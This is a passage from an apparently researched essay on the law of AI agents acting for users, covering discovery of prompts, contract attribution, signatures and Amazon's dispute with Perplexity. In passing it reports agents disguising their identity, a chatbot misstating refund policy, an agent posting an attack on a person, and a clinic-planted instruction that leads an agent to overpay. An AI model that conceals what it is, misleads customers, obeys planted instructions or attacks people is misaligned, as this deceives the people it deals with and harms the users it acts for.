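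An American court could also order Ana herself to hand over records. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on documents that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had made with Anthropic's Claude while preparing a defence. Investigators had found them in a search. Heppner argued that they were protected by attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice, and by the work-product rule, which covers material prepared for litigation. The judge rejected both arguments because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. He left open whether the documents would have been protected if a lawyer had directed the work.

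In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled differently in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself, and the company she was suing wanted records of her ChatGPT use for the case. The judge held that the work-product rule protected the records, and that typing her thoughts into a software tool was not the same as disclosing them to her opponent. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer does her own legal preparation. Neither decision binds other courts.

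Ana's offers to the clinic could never be privileged, since the clinic received them. Her private instructions to her agent are more sensitive. Even if her agent never tells the clinic that she would pay 2,300 euros, the figure is in her prompt and probably in her provider's log. If the dispute reached an American court, the clinic's lawyers could ask for it, and neither ruling would clearly protect an instruction about shopping. Courts in most EU countries allow only much narrower requests for an opponent's documents.

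| Who wants the bargaining | How they might get it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, in a dispute over the price | Its own copy, or a court order for Ana's | Local limits on what one party can demand from another |
| Police | An order to a provider, including one in another EU country | The seriousness of the crime, and approval by a judge |
| Ana's employer | Her work account or laptop | Little, if her agent ran there, apart from privacy and employment law |
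| An advertiser | Buying it from a provider or the clinic | For health data, usually Ana's explicit consent |
| A thief | Breaking into any company that kept a copy | The company's security |

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, shortened the process for police to obtain data. Authorities in one member state can now directly order a service provider in another to produce it, normally within ten days. Whether the regulation covers a particular agent provider depends partly on how central storing users' data is to its service.

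Ana's employer has the weakest legal claim to her records of anyone in the table, but one of the easiest ways to get them. If she uses an agent that her employer pays for, the company's administrators may be able to export her conversations. If she uses her own agent, the clinic can't lawfully tell the employer what she asked, because it is bound by medical confidentiality. Deniability would matter mainly if someone at the clinic disclosed the records illegally or a thief stole them.

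### Who is bound by an unsigned message

Suppose Ana's agent accepts the clinic's price in a message with a MAC but no digital signature. Under American law, she might still be bound. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

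Under section 9 of the model law, a message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can show this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. The official comment treats an electronic agent as the person's tool. A cryptographic signature is therefore useful evidence that Ana is bound, but the clinic can also rely on her emails, her payment or the fact that she turned up.

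The law also defines a signature much more broadly than cryptographers do. Any electronic sound, symbol or process can count if someone adopts it with the intention of signing, so a typed name may be enough. A cryptographically deniable acceptance can therefore still be legally signed. If an agent uses MACs while bargaining and signs only the final terms, a court might decide that "we accept 2,000 euros" had already made the contract. Ana's agent should say at the start that nothing binds either side until both have signed the final terms.

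European law gives signatures somewhat more weight. A court can't reject an electronic signature just because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" one automatically has the same effect as a handwritten signature. A qualified signature requires an approved device and a certificate issued to an identified human, so an agent's own key wouldn't normally qualify. National contract law determines whether the agent's acceptance binds Ana.

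The American model law lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to correct them. This might help a patient who typed 20,000 instead of 2,000 on the clinic's booking page. It is less likely to help Ana, because her agent made the error and the provision was written for people entering information themselves. If the clinic had planted the instruction that made her agent overpay, she could argue fraud instead.

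Companies have also tried to disown what their software told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong statement about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The passenger had a screenshot of the conversation but no signature. Ana would have roughly the same evidence if the clinic's agent promised her a free follow-up, and her case would be harder if the clinic denied that the conversation had happened.

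California law has barred a similar excuse since January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves in court by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The operator of the agent whose post attacked Scott Shambaugh said they had neither ordered nor read it. In a California court, the agent's independence would not have been a defence, but Shambaugh would still have needed a valid claim and the name of somebody to sue.

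### What proof adds once the law has assigned the act

Legal rules like these link an agent to its principal, but they don't establish that a particular agent sent a particular message, or who was using it. Arbel and colleagues compare that task to the checks banks make on their customers, and note that identifying the person in charge comes before deciding whether that person is liable.

In a dispute between Ana and the clinic that treated her, each already knows who the other is. A signature does little to help prove that she paid the deposit, which the bank recorded, or that she had a booking, since she attended the appointment. It helps more when they disagree about the wording, such as whether the price was 2,000 or 2,400 euros. If their copies differ and neither is signed, a court has to decide whom to believe.

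The ten empty appointments are the opposite case. The law would probably hold whoever used the agent responsible for the bookings, but the clinic would first need a signature traceable to a registered person. So cryptographic proof is most valuable between strangers and for proving exact terms. It is much less valuable between parties who have paid, met and written to each other, as in most of a clinic's bookings.

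### Whether an agent has to announce itself

A website may know which customer is using an account without knowing that an agent is acting for them. Amazon is in a dispute over this with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance in a user-agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

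A user-agent string is a line of text that gives a browser's name. It isn't signed, and any program can copy another's, so Amazon was asking for an honest label without cryptographic proof. Perplexity declined to provide one. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the label would have allowed Amazon to recognise and block the assistant.

Sources disagree on whether Amazon would have allowed an agent that identified itself. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from an association of privacy professionals, reads the letter as leaving access open to such an agent. But Ropes & Gray report that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised in the store. If so, Perplexity had an obvious commercial reason not to identify its agent, and other companies will have the same reason wherever identified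 agents are shut out.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and its Californian equivalent. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals judges reasoned that the user had accessed the site, because the assistant is a tool and not a person, and because the user's browser contacted Amazon while Perplexity's servers only sent the browser instructions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had argued for this reading in a brief, called the conclusion legally and technically correct (EFF).

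The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds (McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

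On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, partly because it doesn't identify itself. Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits anyway, so a website that wants to exclude agents doesn't depend entirely on agents identifying themselves.

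The case hasn't settled whether an agent must disclose that it is an agent, but a clinic can require this in its terms. If Ana accepts those terms and her agent poses as a human visitor, she could be in breach. Her provider might also face legal claims. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on a browser running on the user's own device, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court may rule differently on an agent that contacts a website directly from its provider's servers.

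Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If Ana's agent writes to a receptionist, the agent's provider has to make sure the receptionist can tell it is an AI, but the rule doesn't mention informing another agent.

The same article requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The mark shows that a machine wrote the text, but it needn't show whose machine it was or on whose behalf it wrote. The clinic's own model can produce marked text too, so the mark wouldn't stop Ana from saying that the clinic invented her agent's offer.
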